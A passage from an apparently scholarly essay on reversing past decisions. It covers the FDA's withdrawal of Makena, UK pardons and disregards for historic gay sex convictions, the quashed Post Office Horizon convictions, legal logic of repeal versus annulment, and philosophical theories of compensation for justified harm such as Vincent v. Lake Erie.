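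The last of these is hard to believe given PROLONG's trouble recruiting. The advisers' patient representative said that if the drug were on the market, she would find a way to get it rather than join a trial. One adviser feared instead that withdrawal would hurt recruitment, because women would distrust a drug the FDA had just withdrawn. Agency staff expected a new trial to take at least ten years, so keeping Makena on the market until it finished would have left the drug approved for over twenty years without confirmation. Witten agreed that approval would make a trial harder but thought the decision should be based on benefits and risks instead. "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work," one adviser said in response to the argument about unmet need.

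That seems right to me for a drug with known risks, which here include blood clots and depression. Yet women went on receiving the injections during the dispute, so the maker benefited from the delay even though it had the burden of proof at the hearing.

### What withdrawal could not undo

The FDA announced that from the day of the decision nobody could lawfully distribute Makena or its generic versions across state lines. This is closer to repeal than to annulment, because it did not make earlier prescriptions improper. The agency acknowledged that some stock had already been distributed and told patients with questions to talk to their healthcare provider.

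Withdrawing Makena could not undo treatment for women who had already finished it. Each had received up to 20 injections, many of them requiring a clinic visit or a nurse. A study published in 2022 reported more cancer among people whose mothers had received the same hormone during pregnancy. The study has limitations and agency staff regard the risk as unsettled, but if it is real, withdrawal cannot remove it for people already exposed. Witten thought that an ineffective drug on the market may hold back the development of better ones, and withdrawal cannot recover any research lost that way.

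### How often medicine reverses itself

Although Makena's early approval was unusual, treatments already in use often fail later trials, as it did. Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, read every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010, looking for tests of practices that doctors were already using. They counted a medical reversal when such a practice turned out no better than a lesser or older alternative. Of 363 tests, 146 (40 per cent) were reversals, 138 (38 per cent) supported the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

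Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, extended the search to two more journals and to 2017. From 3,017 randomized trials, they excluded those of new treatments and those with positive or inconclusive results, which left 415 candidates. They then dropped 19 that a systematic review contradicted, leaving 396 reversals, or 13 per cent of all the trials. This share is much lower than 40 per cent mainly because the total includes trials of new treatments. Among trials of established practices, the share is about 24 per cent. It is lower in cancer journals, where *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* counts 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or about 13 per cent.

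These findings don't show that a quarter or two fifths of medicine doesn't work, because researchers are more likely to test a practice that somebody already doubts, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. The 2019 survey also defined "established" broadly, including practices that were in guidelines but not in wide use. A negative trial can also be wrong. Systematic reviews confirmed only 53 per cent of the 396 reversals, and the rest had an inconclusive review or none.

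These surveys count how many practices were contradicted but not how many were then abandoned, which is their biggest gap for the question of undoing. Herrera-Perez and colleagues do say that doctors resist giving up ineffective practices and do so slowly. Most medical practices, unlike Makena, were never approved by a regulator on a condition it could enforce.

### Conditions to set in advance

A rule for reversing an action needs a stated outcome, and the Makena approval had one. The agency and the maker had agreed on what PROLONG would measure before anyone saw the results, so Covis could not deny that the trial had failed and could only propose other groups and other measures. If the condition had been that Makena should "prove useful", the argument about the 87 women might have gone on for years.

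The rule should also set a date for the test. The PROLONG trial took nine years. Makena was approved for twelve years, and eight of them had passed before its maker announced the result. The test should also be designed so that the action is unlikely to disrupt it. Early approval of Makena disrupted recruitment in the United States, and the simplest protection is to enrol most of the participants before approving the drug.

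Congress moved in this direction in December 2022 with the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023, which allows the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. The FDA must also set the trial's conditions, which can include a target completion date, by the day of approval. For withdrawals, the act gives the maker a meeting and a written appeal instead of a hearing like Makena's. As Witten notes, the changes didn't apply to withdrawals already in progress, so Makena went through the old procedure. A commentator on JD Supra expected that makers would still have an adequate chance to propose solutions before losing approval. For a case like Makena's, I expect the rules about trials to matter more than the faster withdrawal, because the wait for a result lasted eight years and the proposal and hearing took two and a half.

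Someone must also have the authority to decide, preferably someone who doesn't have to admit a personal mistake. The FDA judged its own approval of Makena, but it had an official from another of its centres run the hearing and left the decision to the commissioner and the chief scientist.

Finally, the regulator should decide in advance what happens if a drug fails its confirmatory trial, or if the trial never takes place. Suppose a regulator gives early approval to 100 drugs, of which 60 work. Each confirmatory trial has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a drug that works and a 2.5 per cent chance of passing one that doesn't. On average, 6 of the working drugs will fail their trials, along with 39 of the 40 useless ones. A regulator that withdraws every drug that fails will then be right in 39 of 45 cases, or 87 per cent. That is accurate enough to make withdrawal the default, but losing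 six useful drugs matters, so a maker should be able to regain approval with a new trial.

A trial that never reports results reveals little about the drug directly, though a maker that expects bad news has less reason to finish quickly. If approval continues until somebody withdraws it, the maker can keep selling the drug while the trial is unfinished. If approval instead expires on a fixed date unless the maker has shown a benefit, delay costs the maker money. This rule would sometimes take a good drug from patients because a war or an epidemic had interrupted its trial, so the regulator would need the power to grant extensions. But the maker would have to request an extension and justify it, and patients would not be left taking an unproven drug because nobody had made a decision.

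## Convictions set aside after moral judgement or evidence changed

Withdrawing Makena stopped future sales but left past prescriptions as they were. A criminal conviction is harder to leave alone because it affects people's record checks and job applications for decades. The state also harms offenders as a means to justice or public safety, and the United Kingdom has twice concluded that it punished large numbers of people who did not deserve it. In the first case, courts had correctly applied laws against consensual sex between men, and later generations judged those laws unjust. In the second, courts convicted Post Office branch managers of theft and fraud because a computer system showed money missing that nobody had taken, so the evidence changed but the moral judgement of theft did not.

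### Disregards and pardons

In 1967 Parliament legalised sex in private between two men over 21 in England and Wales, but laws against buggery and soliciting remained until 2004. Repeal left old convictions on file, so a man convicted in 1960 could still lose a job over it in 2010.

Under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, someone convicted of a same-sex sexual offence can ask the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to disregard the conviction. If it agrees, officials delete the conviction from their records and the law treats the person as if they had never committed the offence. The Home Office's *Historical same-sex sexual conviction disregards and pardons, April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) lists three conditions. The sex must have been consensual, the other person must have been at least 16, and the same act must not be a crime on the day of the decision. Sex in a public lavatory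 is still a crime, so a conviction for it stays. At first the scheme covered only buggery, gross indecency and their military equivalents. Since June 2023 it has covered any abolished offence that the authorities used against same-sex activity, and women can also apply.

The mathematician Alan Turing received a royal pardon in 2013, and the Policing and Crime Act 2017 automatically pardoned other men who had died with similar convictions. PinkNews' *How many people have been pardoned under Turing's Law?* (2018) quotes a minister explaining that a living man gets a pardon only if he successfully applies for a disregard. The pardon itself leaves the conviction standing and gives him no right to money.

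Some men did not want a pardon. George Montague, who was convicted of gross indecency in 1974, said in 2016 that accepting one would mean accepting that he had been guilty, and he asked for an apology instead. His objection was reasonable, because a pardon forgives an offender, and by then the state thought there was nothing to forgive. Under the scheme, a living man also cannot have his record deleted without being pardoned.

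Few people have applied to have historic gay sex convictions disregarded. Estimates of the number of eligible convictions range from about 16,000 (Police Professional, *A third of historical gay sex conviction applications rejected*) to 50,000 (The Independent). By June 2016, 83 of 320 applications had succeeded (Public Law Project, *PLP raises concerns on disregard scheme for historic consensual gay sex offences*), and none of the unsuccessful applicants had appealed. By July 2018, the government had granted 174 pardons to living people, about one for every hundred eligible convictions even on the lower estimate.

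Widening the scheme has done little to change this. In the year to March 2026 the Home Office received 22 applications, down from 36 the year before. Over the two years it disregarded 54 convictions, 49 of them military, and refused 57, with 10 still undecided. It refused 28 because the act would still be a crime and 15 because the police and courts had no record left to delete. The charity Unlock blames the need to apply at all, since men must argue their case over something they may have felt ashamed of for most of their lives.

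### The Post Office convictions

The Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in 1999. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing from branches, and the Post Office prosecuted many of the subpostmasters who ran them. In *Post Office scandal*, Lloyd puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at around 1,000. Some subpostmasters went to prison, and some took their own lives.

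The courts began quashing these convictions in December 2020, one appeal at a time. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *The Overturned Conviction Scheme* counts 111 people who sought compensation after a court had cleared them. In January 2024 a television drama about the scandal caused a public outcry, and in May Parliament quashed the remaining convictions through the *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024*.

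The Act covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and a conviction has to meet five criteria:

- The Post Office or a public prosecutor brought the case.
- The alleged offence took place between 1996 and 2018, in connection with Post Office business.
- The charge was a relevant one, such as theft, fraud or false accounting.
- The defendant worked in a branch that used Horizon, as a subpostmaster, employee or family member, for example.
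- The Court of Appeal had not already considered the conviction.

None of the criteria is about whether the person took any money. According to the explanatory notes to the *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024*, the drafters wanted officials to apply the criteria without judgement or discretion, so that the government would not be deciding who was guilty. The notes call the Act unprecedented and deny that it sets a precedent. This is understandable, because a parliament that can overturn verdicts in bulk could also use that power to help its political allies.

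The last criterion unfortunately leaves someone convicted if they appealed early and lost, perhaps because the faults in Horizon were not yet public, while clearing someone who never appealed. Parliament was reluctant to overrule the appeal judges, so it left out some of the people who had tried hardest to clear their names.

By late 2025, officials had assessed 1,002 people and found that 611 had at least one quashed conviction and 390 were ineligible, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026), a summary of a minister's letter to a parliamentary committee. Scotland passed its own Act, and the Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation* reports 64 quashed convictions out of 100 cases by February 2026. The Northern Ireland Department of Justice's *Post Office (Horizon system) Offences Act 2024* (2024) identified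 12 people. Together that makes nearly 690, on top of those the courts had already cleared.

People with quashed convictions can also claim money. By the end of July 2026 their scheme had paid £319 million and settled 505 of 535 full claims, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). A much larger group never had a conviction but had paid the Post Office for shortfalls that did not exist. Including payments to this group, the government and the Post Office had paid about £1,731 million to over 14,000 claimants by the end of September, according to *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

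Information that is new to a court may not be new to the prosecutor. The Court of Appeal found in 2021 that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with its Horizon accounting system while it prosecuted people on the system's figures. The courts that convicted them made an honest mistake about the facts, but the Post Office cannot claim to have done the same.

### Annulment, repeal and a fine already paid

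Suppose a court fined a man £100 in 1960 under a law that Parliament later removes. If Parliament repeals the law, the state keeps the £100, but if Parliament annuls it, the state never had a right to the money. Governatori and Rotolo, in *Changing Legal Systems*, a two-part paper from 2008, set out to express this difference in formal logic. (Their word for repeal is "abrogation".)

They use defeasible logic, in which a rule supports its conclusion unless something stronger defeats it. A theory contains facts, rules and an order of priority among the rules. They first tried to model legal change without dates and found that this could not handle retroactive changes. In *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory*, however, Rotolo (2010) later concluded that a restricted version could capture a good deal.

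Their solution uses two timelines. One tracks successive versions of the legal system, such as the law as it stood in 1960 and as it stands in 2012. The other, within each version, gives the dates on which its rules apply. A retroactive change leaves the 1960 version as it was but changes which rules the 2012 version applies to 1960. Lawyers can then ask what the man's position in 1960 was according to the law of 2012.

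Here is a small example built on theirs. The man did the forbidden act, and he also has an unrelated conviction for theft. There are four rules:

1. Anyone who does the act is guilty of the offence.
2. If someone is guilty of the offence, the state is entitled to £100 from him.
3. If someone is guilty of the offence, he may not teach.
4. If someone has a conviction for theft, he may not teach.

Parliament now removes rule 1.

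| Conclusion | Before the change | After repeal | After annulment |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is guilty of the offence | Yes | Yes | No |
| The state is entitled to the £100 | Yes | Yes | No |
| He may not teach | Yes | Yes | Yes, because of the theft |
| Someone who does the same act next year is guilty | Yes | No | No |

After a repeal, rule 1 can produce no new conclusions, but the old ones carry over into the new version. Annulment has to do more than delete rule 1, because the state's entitlement came from rule 2, which is unchanged and applied properly at the time. Governatori and Rotolo therefore mark the man's guilt as annulled, extend the mark to everything derived from it, and block whatever is marked. Conclusions with independent support survive, so he is still barred from teaching.

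Even annulment does not refund the £100 the man paid. In this logic, his payment is a fact that annulment cannot change. Annulment removes the state's entitlement to the money, but a further rule has to require the refund. No rule could return time spent in prison, so the most he can get for a prison term is compensation.

Repeal can also be partly retroactive. In Governatori and Rotolo's example, a 2006 rule classes anyone earning under €5,000 as needy, and needy people may live in a council house for free. In 2007 the legislature replaces that rule with a €3,000 limit and gives needy people medical aid. A lawyer might say that someone earning €4,000 keeps the house but does not count as needy for medical aid. The disregard scheme is also partly retroactive. It removes the man's guilt and his record, as annulment would, but does not refund his fine or compensate him for his time in prison.

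The Post Office case is different because the law of theft stayed the same, but the factual premise that someone had taken the money failed. Governatori and Rotolo give a good reason to keep the two kinds of change apart. Suppose the law puts people with high incomes on the top rate of tax, and we learn that Nino, who we thought had a high income, does not. If we use one standard method of revising beliefs to withdraw the claim about his income, we are left with a law that puts everybody on the top rate. Correcting a mistake about Nino's income should change only his tax bill.

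### When circumstances have changed since the wrong

Annulling an old act can harm people who had nothing to do with it. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992) that reversing an old wrong can itself become unjust if circumstances have changed enough. He was writing mainly about land taken from indigenous peoples. In his example, several groups live on a savanna, each with its own waterhole. One group unjustly forces its way into another's waterhole, although it has plenty of water at home. Then a drought dries up every waterhole except the one the intruders have been sharing. Everyone now needs that water to live, so justice requires the owners to share it, and driving the intruders out would be wrong. Waldron calls such an injustice "superseded".

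He also doubted that anyone can work out what the victims would have now if the wrong had never happened. They might have kept the land, sold it or gambled it away, and there may be no fact about what they would have freely chosen.

One reply is that supersession rewards delay. A thief who expects time to improve his claim has a reason to keep what he took and fight every lawsuit. This incentive is a serious worry, but it does not show that the intruders should go thirsty, especially if they are the grandchildren of the people who broke in. Daniel Butt argues that the grandchildren are often less innocent than they look, because each generation commits a wrong of its own if it could repair the original one and declines to. A. John Simmons replies more moderately that the victims' rights can shrink as circumstances change without disappearing, so the victims may still be owed a fair share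 that includes some of what they lost.

Waldron's argument also concerns returning things, and it doesn't rule out other remedies. He approved of symbolic payments, such as those the United States made to Japanese Americans it had interned during the Second World War.

Suppose Ruth, a subpostmaster, had to sell her shop in 2005 after a false conviction. Karim bought it at the market price, borrowed against his house to refit the shop, and now employs three people. Parliament quashed Ruth's conviction in 2024. It would be unfair to make Karim hand back the shop, because he has relied on a sale he had no reason to doubt.

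Karim's claim is weaker than that of the people in the drought, because they would die without the water, whereas he could accept a good price and buy another shop. His reliance is therefore a reason to pay him if anyone moves him, and in practice a reason for the state to pay Ruth instead of moving him. When the wrongdoer can afford to compensate the victim, reliance by third parties usually affects how the wrong is repaired and seldom prevents repair. It is a greater obstacle when the thing is irreplaceable, such as a burial ground, because then somebody must go without it.

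Karim's position also gives no reason to keep Ruth's conviction. She was convicted of taking money that she did not take, and no later change of circumstances could make her guilty. The same goes for the men convicted under the old laws. Clearing them does almost no harm to other people, except where the conviction was really for an assault. The victim may have relied on the verdict for years, which is the best reason to check that the act was consensual before deleting a conviction.

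### How sure a later judgement should be

Legal systems generally refuse to punish people under laws made after the act, because nobody can obey a law that does not exist yet. People don't need this protection from a later law that clears them, which suggests that the state can act on a change of moral opinion with less certainty when it forgives than when it condemns. It should still be fairly sure, because if opinion swings back, as Aaron's did at the trolley switch, the state cannot decently reinstate the convictions.

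When new evidence casts doubt on a conviction, English law requires more certainty as the consequences grow. The CCRC, a public body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice, can send a case to the Court of Appeal if there is a real possibility that the court will quash the conviction. The court quashes it if it finds the conviction unsafe, which doesn't require proof of innocence. To get money under the general compensation law, however, a person needs a new fact showing beyond reasonable doubt that they did not commit the offence. The Horizon scheme only requires claimants to sign a statement that they are innocent. A graduated standard makes sense, because serious doubt is enough to make it wrong to keep calling someone a thief, while a large payment to an actual thief wastes public money. But the general standard for payment seems too strict, since few people can prove that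 they did not do something twenty years ago.

Moral judgements have no standards of proof like these. The disregard scheme avoids the problem by using current law as the test, so no official has to decide whether an old prosecution was immoral. The drawback is that the scheme cannot reverse convictions for conduct that is still an offence. Some men met for sex in public lavatories because being seen together at home was dangerous, and they keep their convictions even if the danger came from laws that Parliament now regrets.

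### One case at a time, or all at once

Britain cleared the subpostmasters all at once but made living men convicted under abolished laws against gay sex apply one by one, even though a change of moral judgement seems better suited to reversal in bulk. If an offence should never have existed, every conviction for it is wrong for the same reason, and nobody needs to reopen the evidence. New information about accounts might clear one subpostmaster and not another.

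This was partly because the old sexual offences also covered assaults and sex with children, so the name of the offence does not show whether the act was harmless. With Horizon, one faulty system had made the evidence unreliable in many cases, and sound evidence was often impossible to recover. Politics mattered too, because a national television audience supported the subpostmasters.

Suppose there are 1,000 convictions. Under individual review, 30 per cent of the wrongly convicted apply, and the reviewers clear 90 per cent of those applicants and nobody who is guilty. Individual review therefore clears 27 per cent of the wrongly convicted. Reversing all the convictions in bulk clears everyone, including anyone who is guilty.

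| Share of the 1,000 wrongly convicted | Innocent people still convicted after individual review | Guilty people cleared in bulk |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 657 | 100 |
| 50% | 365 | 500 |
| 10% | 73 | 900 |

William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes leaving an innocent person convicted ten times as bad as clearing a guilty one, which favours bulk reversal whenever more than about 12 per cent of the convictions are wrong. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold rises to about 58 per cent. It should be higher for sexual offences than for false accounting, because mistakenly clearing a sexual offender may betray a victim. But most of the harm under individual review comes from wrongful convictions that stand because people never apply. These thresholds assume that 30 per cent apply, which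 is high compared with the take-up of disregards, and a lower rate would reduce them.

A state can combine the two methods by clearing everyone outside a list of exceptions. In 2017, Germany's parliament passed a statute annulling convictions for consensual sex between men, except in cases involving force or children under 16. It also offered €3,000 for each conviction and €1,500 for each year or part of a year spent in prison. The annulments were automatic, but men had to apply for the money.

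Even bulk reversal requires some work on individual cases, because people have to find out that they have been cleared. The Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025) reports that the work began with 944 records of possible Horizon convictions in England and Wales, 40 of which contained too little information to trace. Officials had to compare Post Office files, police databases and court records going back decades. They also made mistakes, and recognised only after the initial assessment that 29 people qualified.

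Compensation involves the same choice. Many claimants who had been wrongly charged for Horizon shortfalls took a fixed sum of £75,000, which spared them from documenting losses from long ago. Some now believe it was too little, and the government has announced an independent review for them. A fixed sum also avoids Waldron's question about what would have happened otherwise, but it underpays the people who lost most.

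People the Act doesn't cover must still have their convictions reviewed case by case. The Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters itself, and Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) describes continuing delays in reviewing those cases. Other convictions date from before Horizon, when some branches used a program called Capture that could also produce false shortfalls. Narinder Aujla went to prison for theft in 1998 after Capture showed £10,000 missing from his branch, and he later repaid the full amount in instalments. He applied to the CCRC in June 2025, and it has since referred his case to the Court of Appeal. If he had been convicted on similar evidence from Horizon, Parliament would probably have cleared him in May 2024 without his having to apply.

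## The ship at the dock and compensation for justified harm

Britain owed the subpostmasters money because it had punished people who had done nothing wrong. But people can also owe money for harm they were right to cause. In the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *R. C. Vincent and Another v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910), a crew had damaged a dock to save their ship, which survived. The court approved of their decision, and the justification for it never lapsed, but the court still made the shipowner pay for the damage.

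The steamship Reynolds was unloading at Vincent's dock in Duluth on 27 November 1905 when a storm began. By the time the cargo was off, at about ten that night, the wind had reached fifty miles an hour. The crew signalled for a tug, but none could come. The ship would have drifted away if they had cast off, so they kept her tied to the dock and replaced ropes that chafed or broke, sometimes with thicker ones. The waves kept lifting the ship and throwing her against the dock. Vincent and his co-owner sued for $1,200, and a jury awarded them $500.

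The dock's owners had accused the crew of negligence. The court found that the crew had shown "prudent seamanship", but it upheld the award of damages because they had deliberately held the ship where it would damage the dock. If the storm had disabled the ship and thrown it against the dock, the shipowner would have owed nothing. The court compared the shipowner to a starving man, who may take food without guilt but must pay for it once he can.

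Judge Lewis dissented. He considered the damage an inevitable accident because the ship was lawfully at the dock when the storm broke and could not safely leave. He and the majority seem to have used different baselines. His was a ship already tied up, so the crew merely left things as they were. The majority treated each new rope as a decision to go on using the dock as a buffer. The majority's view is more convincing, though not because of the ropes. With stronger ropes, the crew could have slept through the storm and the ship would have done the same damage. It would be odd if the ship's owner then owed nothing.

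In 1978 the philosopher Joel Feinberg described a similar case in which a life is at stake. A hiker caught in a blizzard finds a locked cabin, breaks a window and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought the hiker may do all this, and that almost everyone would agree he owes the owner compensation.

### Infringing a right and violating it

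Philosophers often describe such cases using a distinction Thomson introduced between infringing and violating a right. Someone infringes a right by acting contrary to it, and violates it if doing so is also wrong. A burglar violates the cabin owner's rights, while the hiker only infringes them. On this account, the hiker's need for shelter from the blizzard outweighs the owner's right but doesn't remove it, so the hiker still has to pay.

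One could object that property rights have exceptions for emergencies, so the hiker infringes nothing. Another American case, *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), makes this more plausible. A family tied their boat to a private dock in a storm, the dock owner's employee cast it off, and the boat was wrecked. The Supreme Court of Vermont allowed the family to sue. So a dock owner may not refuse a ship or cast it off during a storm, and it is hard to see what remains of his right except a claim to payment. If that claim is the only sign that the right survived, the right does little to explain why anyone owes him payment.

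### The reasons that outlast a broken promise

The legal philosopher John Gardner offered a fuller explanation in *What is Tort Law For?* (2011), using an example from Neil MacCormick. A father promises to take his children to the beach today, but one of his students gets into serious trouble, and only he can help. He is right to break the promise, but he has to take the children on the next suitable day, though he never made a second promise.

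A trip tomorrow cannot fulfil an obligation to go today, so the father has a new obligation, but Gardner thinks it rests on the same reasons as the original. People either perform an obligation or fail to, but they can partly satisfy the reasons for it. One reason to keep the promise was to spare the children disappointment. Going tomorrow spares them some of it, and if the weather turns, the ice rink may spare them a little. Similarly, a passenger who should have paid before a bus journey can no longer pay on time, but he can still post the fare, which serves the point of the rule if that is partly to fund the buses. Gardner's continuity thesis is that someone who has breached an obligation should still satisfy the original reasons for it as far as possible.

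It is less obvious how a duty *not* to do something could become a duty to pay. Gardner answers by asking what the duty was for. If the duty not to injure others exists partly because injuries make their lives worse, an injurer can still limit the harm by paying their medical bills and replacing their lost earnings. Similarly, one reason not to smash a dock is that its owners use it to land cargo, and $500 of repairs lets them do that again.

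The reasons persist whether or not the breach was justified, and Gardner takes this to be the lesson of *Vincent*. He calls any breach of an obligation a wrong, even a justified one, so in his terms the crew committed a wrong without acting wrongly. Readers who find this jarring can say instead that the crew infringed a right, without changing the argument.

The thesis also bears on which harm to choose. Part of the father's justification was that the beach would still be there tomorrow, while the student could not wait. An agent who defends a harmful means in this way relies on a repair it has not yet made. If the father never takes the children to the beach, he loses part of his justification for disappointing them, even though the student is safe.

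### Wrongdoing and apology

Several critics complain that the continuity thesis gives too little weight to the wrong itself. Oberdiek (2023), in *Wrongs, Remedies, and the Persistence of Reasons*, attributes versions of this complaint to John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, Stephen Smith, Victor Tadros and Charlie Webb, and defends Gardner against them. To illustrate the complaint, suppose that in a variant of *Vincent* a captain with a grudge rams the same dock on a calm day and also does $500 of damage. The reasons against breaking docks are the same as before, so under the thesis his employer seems to owe the same amount as the owner of the Reynolds, even though the spiteful captain surely owes something more.

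Gardner's defenders can reply that the bill *should* be the same, because the dock is equally broken, and that anything more the captain owes is apology or punishment. This seems right, but then the thesis covers only part of what a wrongdoer owes. Gardner accepts this about apology. An apology expresses an emotion such as remorse, so the case for apologising, unlike the case for mending a dock, depends on having the emotion or a reason to feign it. The thesis still helps to explain why there is something to apologise for, because Gardner holds that reasons nobody can now satisfy become reasons for regret or guilt. The legal philosopher Sandy Steel, who defends the general idea in *Compensation and Continuity* (2020), also allows that a duty to apologise may need a separate explanation.

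The reviewer of that article on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, asks what is supposed to continue. For Gardner it is the reasons, for Ernest Weinrib the duty, and for Arthur Ripstein the victim's right. The dock's owners get their $500 under all three versions, and the reviewer suspects that outsiders will see no real difference between them. Steel thinks all three are defensible.

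### Paying for the use of the dock

Steel (2026), in *Compensation for Permissible Harm*, proposes that people who permissibly cause harm owe compensation as a fair payment for an exceptional permission to use someone else's resources in a way that causes harm. The popular view is that they owe it because they permissibly infringed a right. On Steel's account, the crew could use the dock as a buffer without asking, and the shipowner pays for that permission. This account fits the court's remark that the state must compensate people whose property it takes in an emergency, and it doesn't require saying that the crew wronged anybody.

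On a cruder version of the idea, the shipowner must pay because it gained at the dock's expense. Gardner mentions lawyers who read *Vincent* this way, and thinks they do so to resist its lesson. This version has trouble explaining the amount awarded. Suppose the ship was worth $50,000 and had a 60 per cent chance of sinking if the crew cast off. Using the dock was then worth $30,000 to the shipowner, and any price between $500 and $30,000 would have left both sides better off. The court awarded only the $500 cost of the damage, so the shipowner kept the whole gain. Steel's version can explain the award if a fair price for a forced sale is one that covers the seller's loss.

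A theory of payment for use must also deal with the shipowner's point at trial that wharf owners charge for the security they offer, so perhaps the ship had already paid. But an ordinary mooring fee presumably doesn't cover two nights of battering.

Whichever theory is right, making the shipowner pay gives other captains a financial reason not to wreck a $500 dock to save a $300 boat. It also makes agents less willing to cause harm for a small chance of a benefit, because they would have to pay for the harm even if the benefit never came. This only works if the agent can afford to pay and money can repair the harm.

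### If the ship sinks anyway

Suppose the ropes hold but the waves break up the ship at the dock, so the crew's purpose fails. The shipowner should still pay for the dock, which is just as broken as if the ship had survived. The dock's owners would have received no share of the ship's value if it had survived, so they should not bear part of the loss because it sank. On Steel's account too, the shipowner seems to owe the money, since its crew used the permission. Similarly, someone who hires a van to move house owes the hire charge even if the house sale falls through. If the payment is for a benefit, however, the shipowner received none and perhaps owes nothing. That view has some support in the court's decision, which gave as a reason that the crew had "preserved the ship at the expense of the dock".

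The captain owes the same amount if his justification lapses in one of the other ways. He might learn afterwards that there was a sheltered berth nearby, or he might come to believe that nobody may use another person's property to save their own. The damage is still $500 in either case. As with Jill's prescription, the cases differ in whether he has anything to apologise for.

Compensation is due at a different time from reversal. Casting off during the storm would have reversed the crew's decision to stay at the dock, but it would also have risked the ship, so it made sense only if the reason for staying had lapsed. Paying for the dock does not undo what the crew achieved. The shipowner owes the money as soon as the dock is damaged and has no reason to wait to see how things turn out.

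### When the victim has died

Suppose the ship had crushed a night watchman. Nothing the shipowner does later can even partly undo the watchman's death. On Gardner's account, the reason not to kill him remains, but only as a reason for regret. The shipowner can still compensate the watchman's family for their own losses, such as his wages and the cost of the funeral.

Payments for grief and pain are harder to explain. Gardner thinks they repair nothing in the strict sense and exist mainly to soothe resentment and calm the conflict, which they do by resembling payments that do repair something. His account is rather bleak, and a widow might reasonably see the payment as recognition that her husband's death mattered. But it does explain why such a payment can feel insulting when it comes without acknowledgement. Gardner also thinks these awards have become excessive in Britain and the United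 States.

Neither reversal nor compensation can help the watchman himself, unless the dead have interests that the living can still serve. If they do, somebody might finish the boat he was building for his daughter. *Compensation and Continuity* allows that friends may have duties to honour the dead in this way, but a shipping company probably could not make amends by doing so.

Harms that nobody can compensate should therefore be harder to justify in advance. The crew's decision was easy to defend partly because $500 would leave the dock's owners about as well off as before. If the captain had foreseen that the watchman would die, planning to pay his widow would not have justified saving the ship. Steel's theory is about using another person's resources, and a man's life is not a resource that others may use for a fee.

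### One's own victim or a stranger

The shipowner might point out that $500 would do more good at a hospital than at a dock. In *Should Institutions Prioritize Rectification Over Aid?*, the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas starts from the common view that people should prioritize repairing harms they have wrongfully caused over helping similarly placed strangers. This priority has limits. Someone who has scratched a billionaire's yacht and then sees a child drowning in the marina should help the child first, and should forget about the yacht if he cannot do both.

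Douglas grants for the sake of argument that we should give priority to our own victims, but he finds this surprisingly hard to support. Suppose Anne, a reckless cyclist, knocks Ben over just as a gust of wind knocks Claire over. Their injuries are similar, and Anne can help only one of them, so she helps Claire. If this is wrong, it need not be because Anne is indifferent to Ben, since she may be equally concerned about both and may apologise to him profusely. The need to deter reckless cycling doesn't explain it either, because a rule that made her help somebody, not necessarily Ben, would be just as burdensome and so deter her just as well. Helping Ben also wouldn't make the situation morally the same as if she had never hit him, although Douglas allows that returning stolen property may come closer to that.

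The most promising explanation Douglas finds comes from the legal theorists Tony Honoré and Stephen Perry. They argue that people could not be agents unless the outcomes of their actions belonged to them. Ben's injury belongs to Anne in this sense, but Claire's does not. Douglas leaves open whether the argument succeeds.

Douglas mainly asks whether the priority extends to institutions. Smith and Jones belong to a minority whom the state used to exclude from the ordinary property market. Smith had to live on contaminated land and now has recurrent headaches, while Jones has the same headaches because of a genetic mutation. If the health service starts to favour victims of unjust institutions, Smith gets a cure and Jones loses the treatment he was receiving. That seems unfair to Jones, who had no control over the cause of his illness. Douglas finds no good argument for extending the personal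 priority to institutions. Honoré and Perry's argument does not apply to them, because it is unclear that a country's whole set of laws and agencies acts intentionally, or that anyone should value its agency if it does. He doesn't claim to have refuted the institutional priority, which might be a basic principle that needs no support, but he doubts that people's intuitions about institutions are reliable enough to establish it.

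This argument weakens the dock owners' claim to compensation less than it may seem to, because it concerns a society's institutions taken together. A single shipping company is more like a person, though Douglas notes that even a company's agency is controversial. The company also has a simpler reason to pay its debt first. If it gives the $500 to a hospital instead, the dock's owners have funded the donation without agreeing to it. Once it has paid them, it can give away as much of its remaining money as it likes. This reasoning works best for damaged property, where the victim has lost a definite sum. It does little for Ben, because Anne's help was never his property.

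In practice the conflict is often only about timing. The yacht's owner can wait for his money and will still be owed it later, just as the children could wait for the beach. But someone the agent has endangered and can still save, like the poisoner's victim in the earlier discussion of the trolley switch, usually needs help immediately.

### The order of remedies

If the reasons against a harm require an agent to conform to them as well as she still can, she should begin with whatever comes closest to not having caused it. Before any damage occurs, that means stopping. Psarras's *Corrective Justice, the Continuity Thesis, and the Duty of Care in Negligence* gives the example of a driver who has been speeding but has hit nobody. She has nothing to repair, and the best she can do is keep to the limit for the rest of her journey. But an agent whose justification still holds need not stop. The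 crew of the Reynolds could stay at the dock until the storm passed, but could not then stay another week to moor for free.

Restoration comes next, because a mended dock serves its owners better than money they must spend on mending it. But the repair has to be worth the cost. If it would cost $5,000 and the owners would be equally content with $500, the shipowner should pay them the $500. Similarly, under the international rules on state responsibility, a state need not restore the earlier situation if the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit of doing so instead of paying compensation.

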